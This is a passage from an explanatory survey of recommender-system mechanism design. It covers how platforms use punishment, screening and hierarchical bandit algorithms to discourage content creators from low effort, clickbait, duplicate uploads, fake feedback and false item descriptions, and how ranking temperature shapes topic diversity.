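Much of the gap arises because the bound limits only a single round. An item of effort 3 costs 9, while all creators together earn 1 per round, so they could not keep producing such items. The limit over time is tighter because any creator can stop working in any round, and would do so if the remaining costs exceeded the exposure still to come. From any round onwards, the creators' combined cost per round, averaged with their own discounting, therefore cannot exceed β, and the average value to users cannot exceed β^(1/c), which is 0.95 in this example. PunishUserUtility can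 get arbitrarily close to this limit when all users share one taste. For two groups with nothing in common it reaches 0.67, so no algorithm could improve on it by more than a factor of about 1.4 on average.

### When the platform can't see every item

Like LinHedge, all three algorithms need full information about every new item, shown or not. Hu and colleagues leave the bandit version, in which the platform learns only about the item it shows, as an open problem. A simple example gives a rough idea of how much this limit matters. Suppose the platform measures the quality of the shown item perfectly. With ten creators, someone who publishes worthless items has a one in ten chance of being caught each round, and the highest threshold at which honest work is still worthwhile for creators falls from 0.30 to 0.22. With a hundred creators, it falls from 0.095 to 0.029.

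Noise makes it harder to identify creators who fall below a standard. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024) studies arms, the options a platform can show, that exaggerate how well they suit each user. The platform compares the total reward an arm has promised with the total it has delivered, and permanently removes the arm if the shortfall after n showings exceeds 2√(n log T), where T is the number of rounds. This margin makes it unlikely that bad luck will remove an honest arm. If a platform applied the same margin to quality in a million-round game, it would need about 610 showings to tell an item worth 0.30 from a worthless one.

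In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, a late penalty deters creators as much as an early one because they care only about their total number of showings. A creator with a discount factor of 0.9 would ignore a penalty hundreds of rounds away. This problem is serious for creators with small audiences but minor for a channel whose every video reaches thousands of people, because the platform can judge each of those videos separately.

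The platform must also use a good measure of quality. If it used watch time, it would remove the creator of the useful tap-repair video and keep the one who padded theirs.

### What a wrongful removal costs

Suppose each creator has a 1% chance of falling short by accident in each round, perhaps because of illness or a faulty measurement. This hardly affects incentives, since with ten creators the break-even threshold falls only from 0.300 to 0.298. But the average creator lasts about 100 rounds under PunishHedge, and after about 290 rounds the platform can expect to have removed all ten and have nothing left to show.

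Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins (2023), in *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, consider a platform that asks workers to demonstrate their best performance, rotates among the top performers, and deletes anyone who later falls short once. This rule has an equilibrium with high performance. But they prove that in some cases where all workers are honest and each slips with a small constant probability, the platform almost certainly ends up with a negligible share of the value it could have had.

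Esmaeili and colleagues recommend more forgiving rules, such as UCB or epsilon-greedy, which usually picks the best performer so far and occasionally picks at random. Under these rules, a weak worker gets less work but can recover. They prove that the platform then earns at least what the best honest worker would produce without extra effort, apart from a loss per round that shrinks toward zero, whatever the other workers do. If at least two workers can reach the top level and everyone knows what that level is, there is also an equilibrium in which those workers perform at their maximum. In their model, however, workers value a job in the distant future as much as one today. Creators who discount the future would respond less to a rule that lowers their exposure gradually, which is the problem that removal was meant to solve.

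With full information, PunishHedge would be just as effective if it excluded a creator for only one round and readmitted them as soon as they published an item that met the threshold. Meeting the threshold would still take effort of q^c and earn exposure worth β/P in the next round, so the break-even threshold would be the same. Permanent removal adds nothing at that threshold because exposure beyond the next round is worth barely more than the effort needed to keep it. If accidents happened in 1% of rounds, each creator would miss about one round in a hundred.

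Whether removal is permanent matters when the platform sees only the items it shows. An excluded creator then cannot demonstrate improvement, and the penalty must be large enough to offset the low chance of detection. With ten creators, automatic readmission after one round would support a threshold of only about 0.09, compared with 0.22 under permanent removal. The platform therefore has to choose between strong incentives and tolerance for mistakes.

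Permanent removal also works only if creators believe the platform will carry it out, even against a popular creator. The threat is hardest to believe when PunishUserUtility assigns every user to one creator. If the platform removes that creator, the others have standards of zero, so they have no reason to make anything of value. The platform could calculate new standards, but the proof covers only standards fixed at the start.

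Dropping creators can also worsen the platform's results until creators adapt. *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (2023) simulated a rule that screens for clickbait and found that elimination initially gave the platform higher regret than ordinary UCB. Regret became much lower than UCB's once the simulated creators had adjusted over repeated runs.

### Newcomers and creators without an audience

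Hu and colleagues assume a fixed group of creators who all start together. If the platform has set q just under 0.30 for ten creators, adding an eleventh makes the threshold no longer worth meeting, because it costs each creator nearly 0.09 to meet and the next round's exposure is worth 0.9/11 = 0.082. The platform must then lower its standard, keep the newcomer out, or wait for a creator to quit.

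Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025), in *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, make a similar argument for limiting the number of creators. If n creators share a fixed total reward of 1, their average production cost cannot exceed 1/n without losses, so average quality would fall towards zero if entry continued indefinitely. They also show that some markets limit entry without a ban. Under many schemes that pay creators by quality rank, a newcomer with the same costs as the incumbents cannot expect to profit at any level of quality while the incumbents keep to their equilibrium strategies. This holds when a perfect item costs more than the whole reward and the newcomer's arrival doesn't increase any of the prizes. Because the theorem assumes equal costs, it doesn't cover the newcomer users would most want the platform to admit, who could make better work at lower cost.

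A platform that does admit newcomers has to judge them on little evidence. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (Nguyen, 2025) models a newcomer who chooses a quality level before launch, where quality is the probability that a viewer engages. The platform guarantees the newcomer a number of early showings and promotes them if enough viewers engage. The incentive from promotion depends on how much a small improvement in quality raises the chance of passing. The table applies Nguyen's formula to a newcomer with 20% quality who gets ten showings.

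| Engaged viewers needed, out of 10 | Chance of passing | Increase if quality rises to 21% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 1.3 percentage points |
| 3 | 32% | 3.0 percentage points |
| 8 | 0.008% | 0.003 percentage points |

A high standard can therefore discourage effort, just as a threshold above break-even does in PunishHedge. Nguyen also finds that guaranteed showings increase effort, especially if they come early, whereas forced exploration reduces effort in Hu and colleagues' model. The results differ because Nguyen's creators earn a share of engagement instead of a fixed amount per showing, so better work earns them more from each guaranteed showing.

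PunishUserUtility has no such test. When its best plan assigns every user to one creator, the other nine of the ten creators have standards of zero. The platform will never remove them, but they can't win any users, because the feed assigns users by the standards and ignores the items. This doesn't hurt users in the model, because all creators are equally able. A real platform would have to choose the favoured creator before it knew who was good, and under this rule it would never change that choice, even if another creator made a better item.

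## Misleading previews and duplicate uploads

The removal rules assume that the platform can observe each item's quality. Creators can also gain exposure without changing an item's quality, by making the item look better than it is or by uploading it many times. In most of the models below, each item's quality is fixed, and creators choose only how to present it to users and to the feed.

### Previews that promise too much

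Users decide whether to click on a video based on its title and thumbnail, which the creator chooses. *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* studies this choice in a model called the strategic click-bandit. Each creator has one item with a fixed value μ between 0 and 1, which is the average reward, such as a rating, that the platform records after a click. The creator's choice of preview sets the click rate s, the probability that a user clicks when the feed shows the item. Creators know the platform's algorithm when they choose, keep the same preview throughout, and want as many clicks as possible.

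The platform also wants clicks, but it wants the preview to match the item. In the paper's main example, the platform's utility from one recommendation is

u = sμ − λ(s − μ)²

The first term is the value that clicks bring, and the second is a penalty for mismatch, with weight λ. The click rate that maximises u is (1 + 1/(2λ)) × μ. With λ = 5, this is 1.1 times μ, so the platform accepts a slightly flattering preview for the sake of the extra clicks. For an item with μ = 0.8, the figures are:

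| Click rate s | Value of clicks | Mismatch penalty | Platform's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.640 | 0 | 0.640 |
| 0.88 | 0.704 | 0.032 | 0.672 |
| 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.600 |

Suppose the platform already knows every item's value and always shows the best one. The creator of that item keeps every showing whatever the preview looks like, and therefore picks s = 1. The platform gets 0.600 instead of 0.672 and loses 0.072 per recommendation, or 3,600 over 50,000 rounds. (The paper gives the loss as at least 0.1, but its own formula yields 0.072. The argument needs only a positive loss.)

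The platform gains little if it also knows every click rate and always shows the item with the highest utility. If the second-best item has μ = 0.7, its creator can offer the platform at most 0.515, by choosing s = 0.77. The best creator offers 0.600 even at s = 1, so it wins every round. Competition restrains the best creator only when a rival's item is nearly as good. Against a rival with μ = 0.78, who can offer 0.639, the best creator has to stop at a click rate of about 0.96, and the platform still loses 0.033 per round.

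The paper proves that both of these fully informed platforms lose an amount proportional to the number of rounds in every equilibrium if one item is strictly best and its creator's ideal click rate is below 1. The losses therefore come from incentives, and better estimates of μ and s would not prevent them.

### Screening out exaggeration

The proposed repair is UCB-S, short for "UCB with screening". It threatens creators with removal, as Hu and colleagues' rules do, but for a misleading preview instead of low effort. The platform starts without knowing any click rate or value, and proceeds as follows:

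1. For each creator, it keeps a range of plausible click rates and a range of plausible values. Each range extends √(2 log T / number of observations) on either side of the average so far. Every showing counts as an observation of the click rate, but only clicks give observations of the value.
2. It shows the remaining creator whose range of values has the highest upper end. The click rate plays no part in this choice.
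3. It works out which click rates it would want for the plausible values. If the creator's plausible click rates all lie above or all lie below these, it removes the creator permanently.

If the platform has removed every creator, it picks from all of them at random for the remaining rounds. A creator who chooses exactly the desired click rate has a chance of at most 1/T² of being removed by mistake.

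In a game of 50,000 rounds, if the averages match the true rates, the platform would remove the creator with μ = 0.8 after about 6,600 showings at s = 1, and the creator would have about 6,600 clicks. At s = 0.88, a creator shown in every round would collect 44,000 clicks. Small exaggerations are safe, however. At s = 0.92, the platform would need about 62,000 showings to be sure of the exaggeration, more than the game contains.

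Creators use this leeway in equilibrium. With K creators, the best one's click rate differs from the desired rate by order √(K log T / T), which shrinks as the length of the game, T, grows. Weaker creators can exaggerate more, roughly in proportion to how far their value falls below the best creator's. The feed rarely shows them, so the platform collects little evidence of their exaggeration, and the exaggeration does little harm. In every equilibrium, the platform's regret is at most of order √(KT log T). The paper also proves that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(KT), even in the equilibrium best for the platform.

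The simulations used four creators with values of 0.75, 0.725, 0.7 and 0.675, who all started at a click rate of 1. After each of 20 epochs of 50,000 rounds, every creator adjusted their click rate slightly in the direction that would have brought more clicks. Under UCB-S, the best creator ended close to the desired rate of 0.825. The others stayed above their desired rates, and the gap was larger for creators with lower values. Under ordinary UCB, all four stayed close to 1. UCB-S did badly in the first epochs because it removed so many creators that it often chose at random.

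The proofs cover creators who keep one preview for the whole game, and the paper leaves open what happens when they can change it. A rough calculation suggests that timing matters. Over 50,000 showings, the creator with μ = 0.8 can avoid removal while collecting about 2,200 more clicks than the desired rate would bring. If the creator spreads these extra clicks evenly, the platform loses about 500 in utility. If the creator instead uses an honest preview for the first 31,000 showings and then switches to s = 1, the number of extra clicks is the same, but the platform loses about 1,300, because the penalty rises with the square of the mismatch.

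### Why copies attract exposure

Suppose a feed has ten creators with one item each and spends 10% of its showings on exploration, choosing an item uniformly at random. Each creator gets 1% of all showings this way. If one creator uploads 90 copies of their item, that creator has 91 of the 100 items and gets 9.1% of all showings through exploration, while every other creator's share falls to 0.1%. A rival who needs 100 exploratory showings to prove an item's worth would wait an average of 100,000 total showings instead of 10,000.

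*Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (Shin, Lee and Ok, 2021) was the first paper to analyse duplicate uploads in a bandit model. Each creator has a few original items and decides before the first round which to upload and how many copies to make, at no cost. A copy is exactly as good as its original. Creators earn a fixed share of the rewards that their items generate.

UCB1, the standard version of UCB, has no uniform exploration, but it also rewards copying because each copy starts with an empty record and so gets a large exploration bonus. Over a million rounds, the usual guarantee for UCB1 allows up to about 690 showings of an item with an average reward of 0.5 when the best item has 0.9. A thousand copies of the weaker item could therefore get up to 690,000 showings in total. Shin and colleagues prove that under UCB1 a creator gains by adding another copy of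 each original, regardless of what the items are worth or what other creators do. Creators would therefore never stop copying, and once the number of inferior copies is of order T/ln T, the feed's regret can grow in proportion to time.

YouTube and other platforms have policies against duplicate content, but Shin and colleagues note that automatic detection can be costly and inaccurate. Their own remedies require the platform to know only who uploaded each item.

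### Choosing the creator before the item

The simplest remedy is to pick a creator uniformly at random in each round and then use a bandit algorithm to choose among that creator's items. Copies then bring no extra showings, but a poor creator always gets as much exposure as a good one. With five creators whose items have average rewards of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the feed would lose 0.2 per round compared with always showing the best item, or 200,000 over a million rounds.

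Hierarchical UCB, or H-UCB, keeps the two stages but learns in both. It first treats each creator as a single arm and picks the one with the highest value of

average reward from all of the creator's items + √(2 ln t / showings of the creator)

where t is the current round. It then applies the same kind of formula to the chosen creator's items, using only that creator's showings. A new copy now competes for exploration with its owner's other items and takes nothing from other creators. If the owner has several originals, copies also make it harder for the feed to find the best one, which lowers the creator's average and costs them showings.

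Shin and colleagues prove that under H-UCB a creator never gains by uploading duplicates, whatever other creators do. Some creators may not lose by it either, such as one who duplicates their only item, but a tiny fee per upload would give them a reason not to. If every creator knows their best item and uploads only that, the feed's regret in the five-creator example is at most about 2,300 over a million rounds. This bound depends on the number of creators, not the number of items.

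However, H-UCB encourages creators to upload only their best item, because any other item lowers their average while the feed tries it out. The model has a single audience, so users lose nothing when a creator holds back a second-best item. On a platform where tastes vary, a cook who also makes good travel diaries might withhold them, and users who would have liked them would miss out.

H-UCB also relies on the platform being able to tell creators apart. It removes the advantage of uploading 90 extra copies, but a person who opened 90 extra accounts would regain it. Shin and colleagues argue that accounts are harder to multiply than items because creators have to register with genuine identification, such as a bank account or social security number.

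Some creators might upload copies even when they gain nothing by it, and H-UCB can then fail to find the best item among the many uploads. Robust Hierarchical UCB, or RH-UCB, considers only a random sample of at most L × ln T items from each creator, where the platform chooses the constant L. It also gives each creator a larger exploration bonus so that the feed has time to try the sampled items. If a creator copies three originals equally often and L = 3, the sample in a million-round game has 41 items, and the chance that it contains no copy of the best original is less than one in ten million. With RH-UCB, the feed's regret grows like √T × ln T, compared with ln T for H-UCB when creators behave as expected.

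Shin and colleagues simulated five creators with the average rewards given above. Under UCB1, the weakest creator's income rose almost in proportion to the number of copies they made. The strongest creator gained less from copying, since UCB1 already showed their item most of the time. Neither creator gained from copying under H-UCB or RH-UCB.

In a harder test, every creator had three originals. The three weakest creators uploaded 1,000 copies of each. The two strongest uploaded their best item 10 times and each inferior one 100 times, so the best item made up less than 5% of the strongest pair's uploads. H-UCB's regret grew almost in proportion to time, while RH-UCB found the best creator and the best item. But when only the best creator did not copy, H-UCB did better than RH-UCB. The choice between them therefore depends on how many good creators the platform expects to copy carelessly.

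### When creators don't know which item is best

H-UCB's guarantee assumes that creators know how good each of their items is. Shin, Esmaeili and Hajiaghayi (2023), in *Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents*, instead assume that creators know only the range of quality their work tends to have, much as a video maker can judge from past uploads how a new one might do. They prove that, under this assumption, H-UCB no longer prevents copying in some cases, and UCB1 can reward copying even when a platform has only one creator.

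To see why, suppose one creator has two items, and each is equally likely to be good (it pleases every user) or bad (it pleases no one). The creator copies one of them without knowing whether it is good. The copy makes a difference only if one item is good and the other is bad, and in that case the creator is equally likely to have copied either. The table shows how many users the creator pleases in this case, calculated with the UCB1 formula.

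| Rounds played | No copy | Good item copied | Bad item copied | Average with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |

In round 7, the feed gives the bad item a second try if there are no copies. If there are two good items, it postpones that try, and if there are two bad items, it hasn't yet retried either one. Copying therefore benefits the creator if the game ends after round 7. In rounds 8 and 9, the feed retries both bad items, and copying leaves the creator worse off. Shin and colleagues' proof also uses a game that ends just before the feed would show two bad items in a row. The result shows that H-UCB's guarantee doesn't hold, but it doesn't show that creators could make large or dependable gains from copying.

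Their repair replaces UCB with "explore-then-commit", which shows every item a fixed number of times and then settles on the one with the best record. Each bad item now gets its full quota of showings however many good items there are, so copying a good item doesn't reduce the showings given to bad ones, and copying a bad item adds another quota. With several creators, the feed again compares creators first. When it moves from exploring creators to exploiting the best one, it erases the records of individual items, which keeps the two stages separate enough for the proof to work.

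The fixed quotas require the platform to know the smallest possible difference in quality between two items, although Shin and colleagues describe ways to relax this. If that difference is 0.1 and ten creators upload up to three items each, their formula requires about 261,000 rounds of exploration out of a million. They leave open whether any rule that adapts as it explores could also make copying pointless.

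### Fake reactions and withheld value

Creators can also try to buy good feedback, as when a restaurant offers diners a free dessert in the hope of a better rating. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, model each creator as an arm with a limited budget for changing its own recorded rewards, and assume that creators want to be shown as often as possible. They find that three ordinary algorithms are robust to this manipulation without modification. These are UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with roughly its estimated probability of being the best.

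A fixed amount of manipulation has less effect on an item's average reward the more often the item is shown. Suppose an item is worth 0.2 less per showing than the best one, and its creator can add a total of 100 to its rewards. After 500 showings, this raises the item's average by 0.2, just enough to hide the difference. After 5,000 showings, it raises the average by only 0.02. The creator gains about 500 showings, and the platform loses 0.2 on each, for a total loss of about 100, the same amount the creator added. Feng and colleagues prove that regret under all three algorithms is at most of order B or K ln T, whichever is larger, where B is the combined budget of all arms except the best.

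Under UCB, an arm's best strategy, whatever the other arms do, is to spend its whole budget the first time the feed shows it. Even then, the platform's loss is proportional to B. In simulations with three arms and 10,000 rounds, regret rose roughly in line with the budget, and Thompson sampling did better than the other two algorithms.

This robustness depends on two conditions. First, budgets must grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T. An enticing thumbnail works at every showing with no further spending, which is why clickbait defeats UCB even though bought ratings don't. Second, nobody can lower the best arm's recorded rewards. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker who could do so needed a budget of only order ln T to make UCB or epsilon-greedy lose a constant amount per round. By this reasoning, fake complaints about a rival are much more dangerous than fake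 praise for one's own work.

Creators may also keep part of an item's value for themselves, for example by filling a good video with sponsors' messages. Braverman and colleagues studied this problem, in which two arms that receive 1 and 0.8 per round can both do well by passing on nothing to a low-regret learner. This lasts only while the learner picks them equally often. If it starts to favour one arm, the other can punish that arm by passing on its full value whenever it is picked.

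Braverman and colleagues' remedy resembles a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The learner asks each arm for its average reward and compensates it by a formula under which a truthful answer earns the arm the most. In every remaining round, the learner picks the arm that gave the highest answer, but drops it if it ever gives the learner less than the second-highest average. In the example, the better arm gives the learner 0.8 and keeps 0.2. No mechanism can guarantee the learner more than the second-highest average in every case, because the best arm only has to beat its closest rival.

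The mechanism works less well if arms can't pass on more in a round than they received, since the learner's extra loss then grows like T^(2/3). *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* reduces this loss to about √(KT log T) by dropping arms with poor reported results during the learning phase and paying cash bonuses at the end. The risk of early removal discourages arms from withholding value, so a smaller bonus is enough to keep them honest. In *Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail Over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms* (2024), the same three researchers, Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, find that arms that can communicate with one another can keep almost all the value under any low-regret algorithm, even if they can't observe the full history of the game.

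### False descriptions of an item

A feed that matches items to users may depend on tags, categories and descriptions that creators provide. The user from the first section has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), where the second number stands for interest in travel. The recipe video at (0.9, 0.1) is worth 0.62 to this user, and the travel diary is worth 0.84. If the cook adds travel tags and the feed records the video as (0.9, 0.4), its score rises to 0.86. The feed then shows the recipe instead of the travel diary, and the user loses 0.22 in value.

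Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a feed that relies on creators' descriptions loses an amount proportional to the number of rounds in every equilibrium, except where choosing at random would do well anyway. This is true even if the feed is given users' exact preferences. Creators face no penalty for exaggerating, so each one claims to be an ideal match for every user, and the descriptions no longer carry information.

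Their rule limits the damage by removing creators who deliver much less than they promise. In a million-round game, the cook who promises 0.86 and delivers 0.62 would be removed after about 960 such showings. More generally, rivals who misreport can take at most on the order of √T showings from a truthful creator over T rounds.

The platform's task is harder if it must also learn which features users like, because false descriptions distort what it learns. Kleine Buening and colleagues' second algorithm, OptGTM, keeps a separate estimate of those preferences for each creator, so that one creator's lies can't get another removed. It removes a creator when even a cautious prediction of their total reward exceeds a generous estimate of what they delivered. For each past showing, it uses the prediction it could have made at the time, because the platform has fitted the latest estimate to the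 same rewards and that estimate would tend to agree with them.

A simulation followed five creators over 20 epochs of 10,000 rounds. LinUCB, a standard algorithm for items with known features, did better than OptGTM at the start, when all the creators were honest. By the end, creators had learned to exploit LinUCB, and it did almost as badly as choosing at random. OptGTM's results hardly changed. Creators still misreported their features under OptGTM, but this had little effect on which items it showed.

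Both guarantees from Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that creators never undersell an item, but a creator can benefit from doing so. Suppose an item is worth 1 to half of all users and 0 to the rest, while a rival's item is worth 0.4 to everyone. If the first creator claims 0.5 for every user, the feed always picks their item, and half the users get nothing when they could have had 0.4. The total reward still matches the total promised, so comparing the two doesn't expose the false claims.

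*COBRA* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2025) checks each creator against a prediction based on all the other creators' data. Pooling data this way speeds up learning. With d features and N creators, regret in every equilibrium is of order d√T + √(NT), apart from logarithmic factors, whereas OptGTM's bound grows with N to the power 2.5. But the check is only as reliable as the other creators' reports. Li and Zhong (2026), in *MESHA*, point out that COBRA's guarantee rests on an assumption that can fail when several creators misreport at once. They also argue that OptGTM's proof takes for granted that each creator's false features still predict the item's true value under some set of weights.

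Li and Zhong study a platform that wants to identify the best arm within a fixed number of trials, as an employer might when interviewing candidates. The leading algorithms for this task use reported features to choose which arms to test, and skip any arm whose reward seems predictable from those of other arms. Weaker arms can exploit this in what Li and Zhong call a starvation attack. Suppose that only the first of two features affects the reward. The best arm truthfully reports (0.5, 0) and has a reward of 0.5. Two rivals with rewards of 0.45 report (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1). The average of their reports points in the same direction as the best arm's features, so the algorithm can skip the best arm and test only the rivals. Both yield 0.45, so the algorithm estimates that the first feature adds half as much to the reward as it really does. It then predicts a reward of 0.25 for the best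 arm and rejects it untested. Comparing reported features with rewards doesn't expose the rivals, because their rewards fit their false features perfectly.

MESHA, Li and Zhong's algorithm, prevents this by testing all remaining arms equally often, whatever they report. After each stage it removes arms whose results fall clearly short of their promises and keeps at most the best half of the original group, then at most a quarter, and so on until one is left. With 16 arms and four features, the theorem's guarantee of getting within 0.1 of the best arm applies only after about 7.6 billion trials. In Li and Zhong's simulations, which used far less demanding conditions than the proof, MESHA found the best arm in settings where the feature-based algorithms failed.

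## How ranking settings affect which topics get made

Creators choose the topic of their items as well as the quality, and competition can push them all toward the same topic. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform with many sports fans and fewer travel enthusiasts. Suppose that 60% of users want sport, 40% want travel, and each of two creators picks one topic. The feed shows each user a matching item if one exists and a random item otherwise. The platform pays creators per view, whether or not the item matches the user.

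As in the two-publisher search game, both creators can settle on the larger topic, sport. Each then gets 50% of all views and would get only 40% by switching to travel, so neither switches, and 40% of users see nothing they want. Unlike the search game, this game has no other pure equilibrium. If only one creator covers travel, they can raise their share of views from 40% to 50% by moving to sport. If both cover travel, either can raise their share from 50% to 60% by doing the same.

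Travel gets covered if a third creator joins, or if the platform pays only for views by users whose interests match the item. The table gives the equilibrium in each case and what a creator would earn by deviating from it.

| Case | Equilibrium | Each sport creator earns | After switching to travel | The travel creator earns | After switching to sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two creators, paid per view | Both on sport | 0.50 | 0.40 | – | – |
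| Three creators, paid per view | Two on sport, one on travel | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Two creators, paid per matched view | One on each | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

With n creators and two topics, someone covers the smaller topic if its share of users is above 1/n under pay per view, or above 1/(n + 1) under pay per matched view. In this example, switching to pay per matched view helps the minority as much as adding one creator. If only 5% of users want travel, the platform needs more than 20 creators before one covers it under the first rule, and more than 19 under the second.

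### Exposure games and temperature

Real creators can blend topics, and real feeds don't always show the best match. Hron and colleagues allow for both in their exposure game. The feed has already learned users' tastes from past data and no longer changes. Each creator picks an item embedding of length 1, which means choosing its topic but not its quality, and wants as many views as possible. The chance that a given user sees creator i's item is

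exp(score_i / τ) / [sum of exp(score_k / τ) over all creators k]

This is the softmax formula with temperature τ. LinHedge uses the same formula, with the learning rate in place of 1/τ and a creator's past total in place of the current item's score. In an example where sports fans have the embedding (1, 0) and travel enthusiasts (0, 1), the feed chooses between a pure sport item and a pure travel item. It shows a sports fan the sport item more than 99.9% of the time at τ = 0.1, 73% at τ = 1 and 52% at τ = 10. At τ = 0, it always shows the top-scoring item. A positive temperature can represent deliberate exploration or the attention users give to lower positions on the screen. Only the temperature's size relative to the scores matters, since doubling both leaves the probabilities unchanged.

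Hron and colleagues prove that every exposure game has a mixed equilibrium but that some have no pure one. Their simplest example has two creators, a temperature of zero, and three equally large groups of users whose tastes point in directions 120° apart. Wherever one creator places an item, the other can win two-thirds of the users by placing an item between the two tastes that the first item matches worst. Both creators can't have two-thirds at once, so at least one can always gain by moving.

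The sport and travel example can also lack a pure equilibrium. At τ = 0, both creators making pure sport is still an equilibrium. But at τ = 0.01, a creator who tilts their item 3° toward travel raises their share of views from 50% to 68%. Sports fans still see the tilted item 47% of the time because it matches them almost as well as the rival's, while travel enthusiasts see it 99% of the time. The rival can then tilt a little further. Once both items lean far enough toward travel, one creator does better by going back to pure sport.

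Hron and colleagues prove that, for two creators and embeddings without negative entries, the only possible pure equilibrium at any positive temperature is for both creators to match the average user. In this example, both would make an item at (0.83, 0.55). At temperature τ = 1 this is an equilibrium, because a creator who switched to pure sport would drop from 50% to 47% of views. At τ = 0.1 the same switch would raise the creator's share to 50.7%, so no pure equilibrium exists.

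### Why more exploration can reduce variety

As an item matches a user better, its creator's chance p of being shown to that user rises at a rate of p(1 − p)/τ, where τ is the temperature. At a high temperature, p is close to 1/n for every user, so all users count equally and the creator does best by matching the average of their tastes. At a low temperature, p is close to 0 or 1 for most users, so small changes to the item hardly affect what they see. Creators then concentrate on users who could plausibly be shown either their item or a rival's. Hron and colleagues observe "protective positioning", in which a creator serves one group but leans toward the members whom a rival might take.

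With four creators and two equally large groups of users whose tastes have nothing in common, one equilibrium at a temperature of τ = 0.2 has two creators serving each group, all within 1° of its taste. At a high enough temperature, all four make an item halfway between the groups. Hron and colleagues prove that, in general, for any gain, however small, there is a temperature above which no creator can gain more than that by moving away from the average taste.

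Platforms often explore in order to give niche items a chance. In this model, a high temperature discourages niche work because the feed shows a travel diary to many people who don't want it and withholds it from some who do. (The number of items is fixed here, although exploration can also change how much creators publish.)

When the temperature is high, though, creators gain little by moving toward the average. In the two-creator example at τ = 10, someone who makes pure travel items against a rival at the average gets 49.2% of views instead of 50%. At τ = 1, the same choice lowers their share by more than seven percentage points. A creator who enjoys travel, or is better at it, would accept the small loss at τ = 10, so the prediction that heavy exploration makes everyone's work alike depends on creators caring only about exposure.

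### Auditing a feed before launch

Platforms usually test a new ranking rule on a random sample of users. Hron and colleagues point out that this is a poor way to measure effects on creators, who may take months to adapt. A platform also can't assign creators to separate versions of the feed without restricting each creator's work to part of the audience. They instead propose computing, before the new rule is introduced, what creators would make in equilibrium under it.

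They demonstrated this audit on film ratings from 943 MovieLens users and listening data from 13,698 LastFM users. For each dataset they varied four settings:

- the method for learning embeddings, which either allowed negative entries (probabilistic matrix factorization) or did not (non-negative matrix factorization)
- the number of entries per embedding, 3 or 50
- the temperature, 0.01, 0.1 or 1
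- the number of creators, 10 or 100

In each of the 48 combinations, simulated creators repeatedly adjusted their items in whatever direction would have increased their exposure. The researchers trained the feed from five random starting points and ran the creator simulation ten times on each trained feed. They then discarded results that a mathematical test showed weren't even locally stable.

At a temperature of 1, creators converged on the same content, regardless of the number of creators or the size of the embeddings. At lower temperatures they spread out, though some still formed small clusters. Hron and colleagues suspect that these clusters come partly from the simulation, because two creators who reach the same point receive identical updates and can never separate.

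The audit also measured which users the new content would suit. Men make up 71% of the MovieLens users, and creators' items favoured men more strongly with 50 entries per embedding than with 3. Non-negative embeddings consistently tilted content further towards men. On LastFM, larger embeddings gave creators more reason to make music close to what male artists already made. Larger embeddings describe tastes in finer detail, which lets creators target groups more precisely, and here the larger group benefited.

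These are predictions about simulated creators, scored by the feed's estimate of what people like. Hron and colleagues had no platform data to check whether real creators move in the same directions. The audit also assumes that creators can place an item exactly where they want in the embedding space. In practice, they can change a video but can't see its embedding.

### When better items cost more

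In *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022) let creators choose quality as well as topic. Making an item costs the length of its embedding raised to the power c, as in Hu and colleagues' model, and the item earns 1 for each user who sees it. The feed has access to every item's embedding and always shows the best match. A pure equilibrium never exists, because a creator who is tied with a rival can win with a tiny improvement, and one who is ahead can save money by lowering quality slightly. Creators therefore randomise. Jagadeesan and colleagues call the direction of an item's embedding its genre and ask whether creators all choose one genre or spread over several.

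For two equally large groups whose tastes are an angle θ apart, creators split into genres when

c > 2/(1 − cos θ)

The threshold is 2 for groups with nothing in common, 4 for groups 60° apart and 10 for groups 37° apart. It is 50 for the users at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8).

Splitting starts when a small tilt toward one group wins more users than it loses. In an example with two groups 60° apart, a creator has an item of middling quality, and all rivals make items halfway between the groups. Tilting the item by 10° at the same cost raises the expected number of users won by about 5.5% if c = 6, but lowers it by about 1.5% if c = 3. When c is high, most rivals' items are close to the top quality, so a slightly better match beats many of them.

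When c is above 2, creators split at slightly smaller angles than those at which PunishUserUtility would use two specialists (37° instead of 42° at c = 10).

Unlike in the opening example, adding creators doesn't affect whether they split. It lowers the quality each creator can produce without losing money, but doesn't change the trade-off between the two groups. While creators stay in one genre, they choose the direction that maximises the product of all users' values. With 60% sports fans and 40% travel enthusiasts, this is (0.77, 0.63), which gives the minority more weight than the simple average, (0.83, 0.55).

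Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that for two equal groups and a finite number of creators, an equilibrium has either one genre or infinitely many, apart from some technical exceptions. When creators split, they randomise over many blends rather than forming one camp per group, because none of them knows exactly what rivals will make. Equilibria with exactly two genres occur only in the limit of infinitely many creators.

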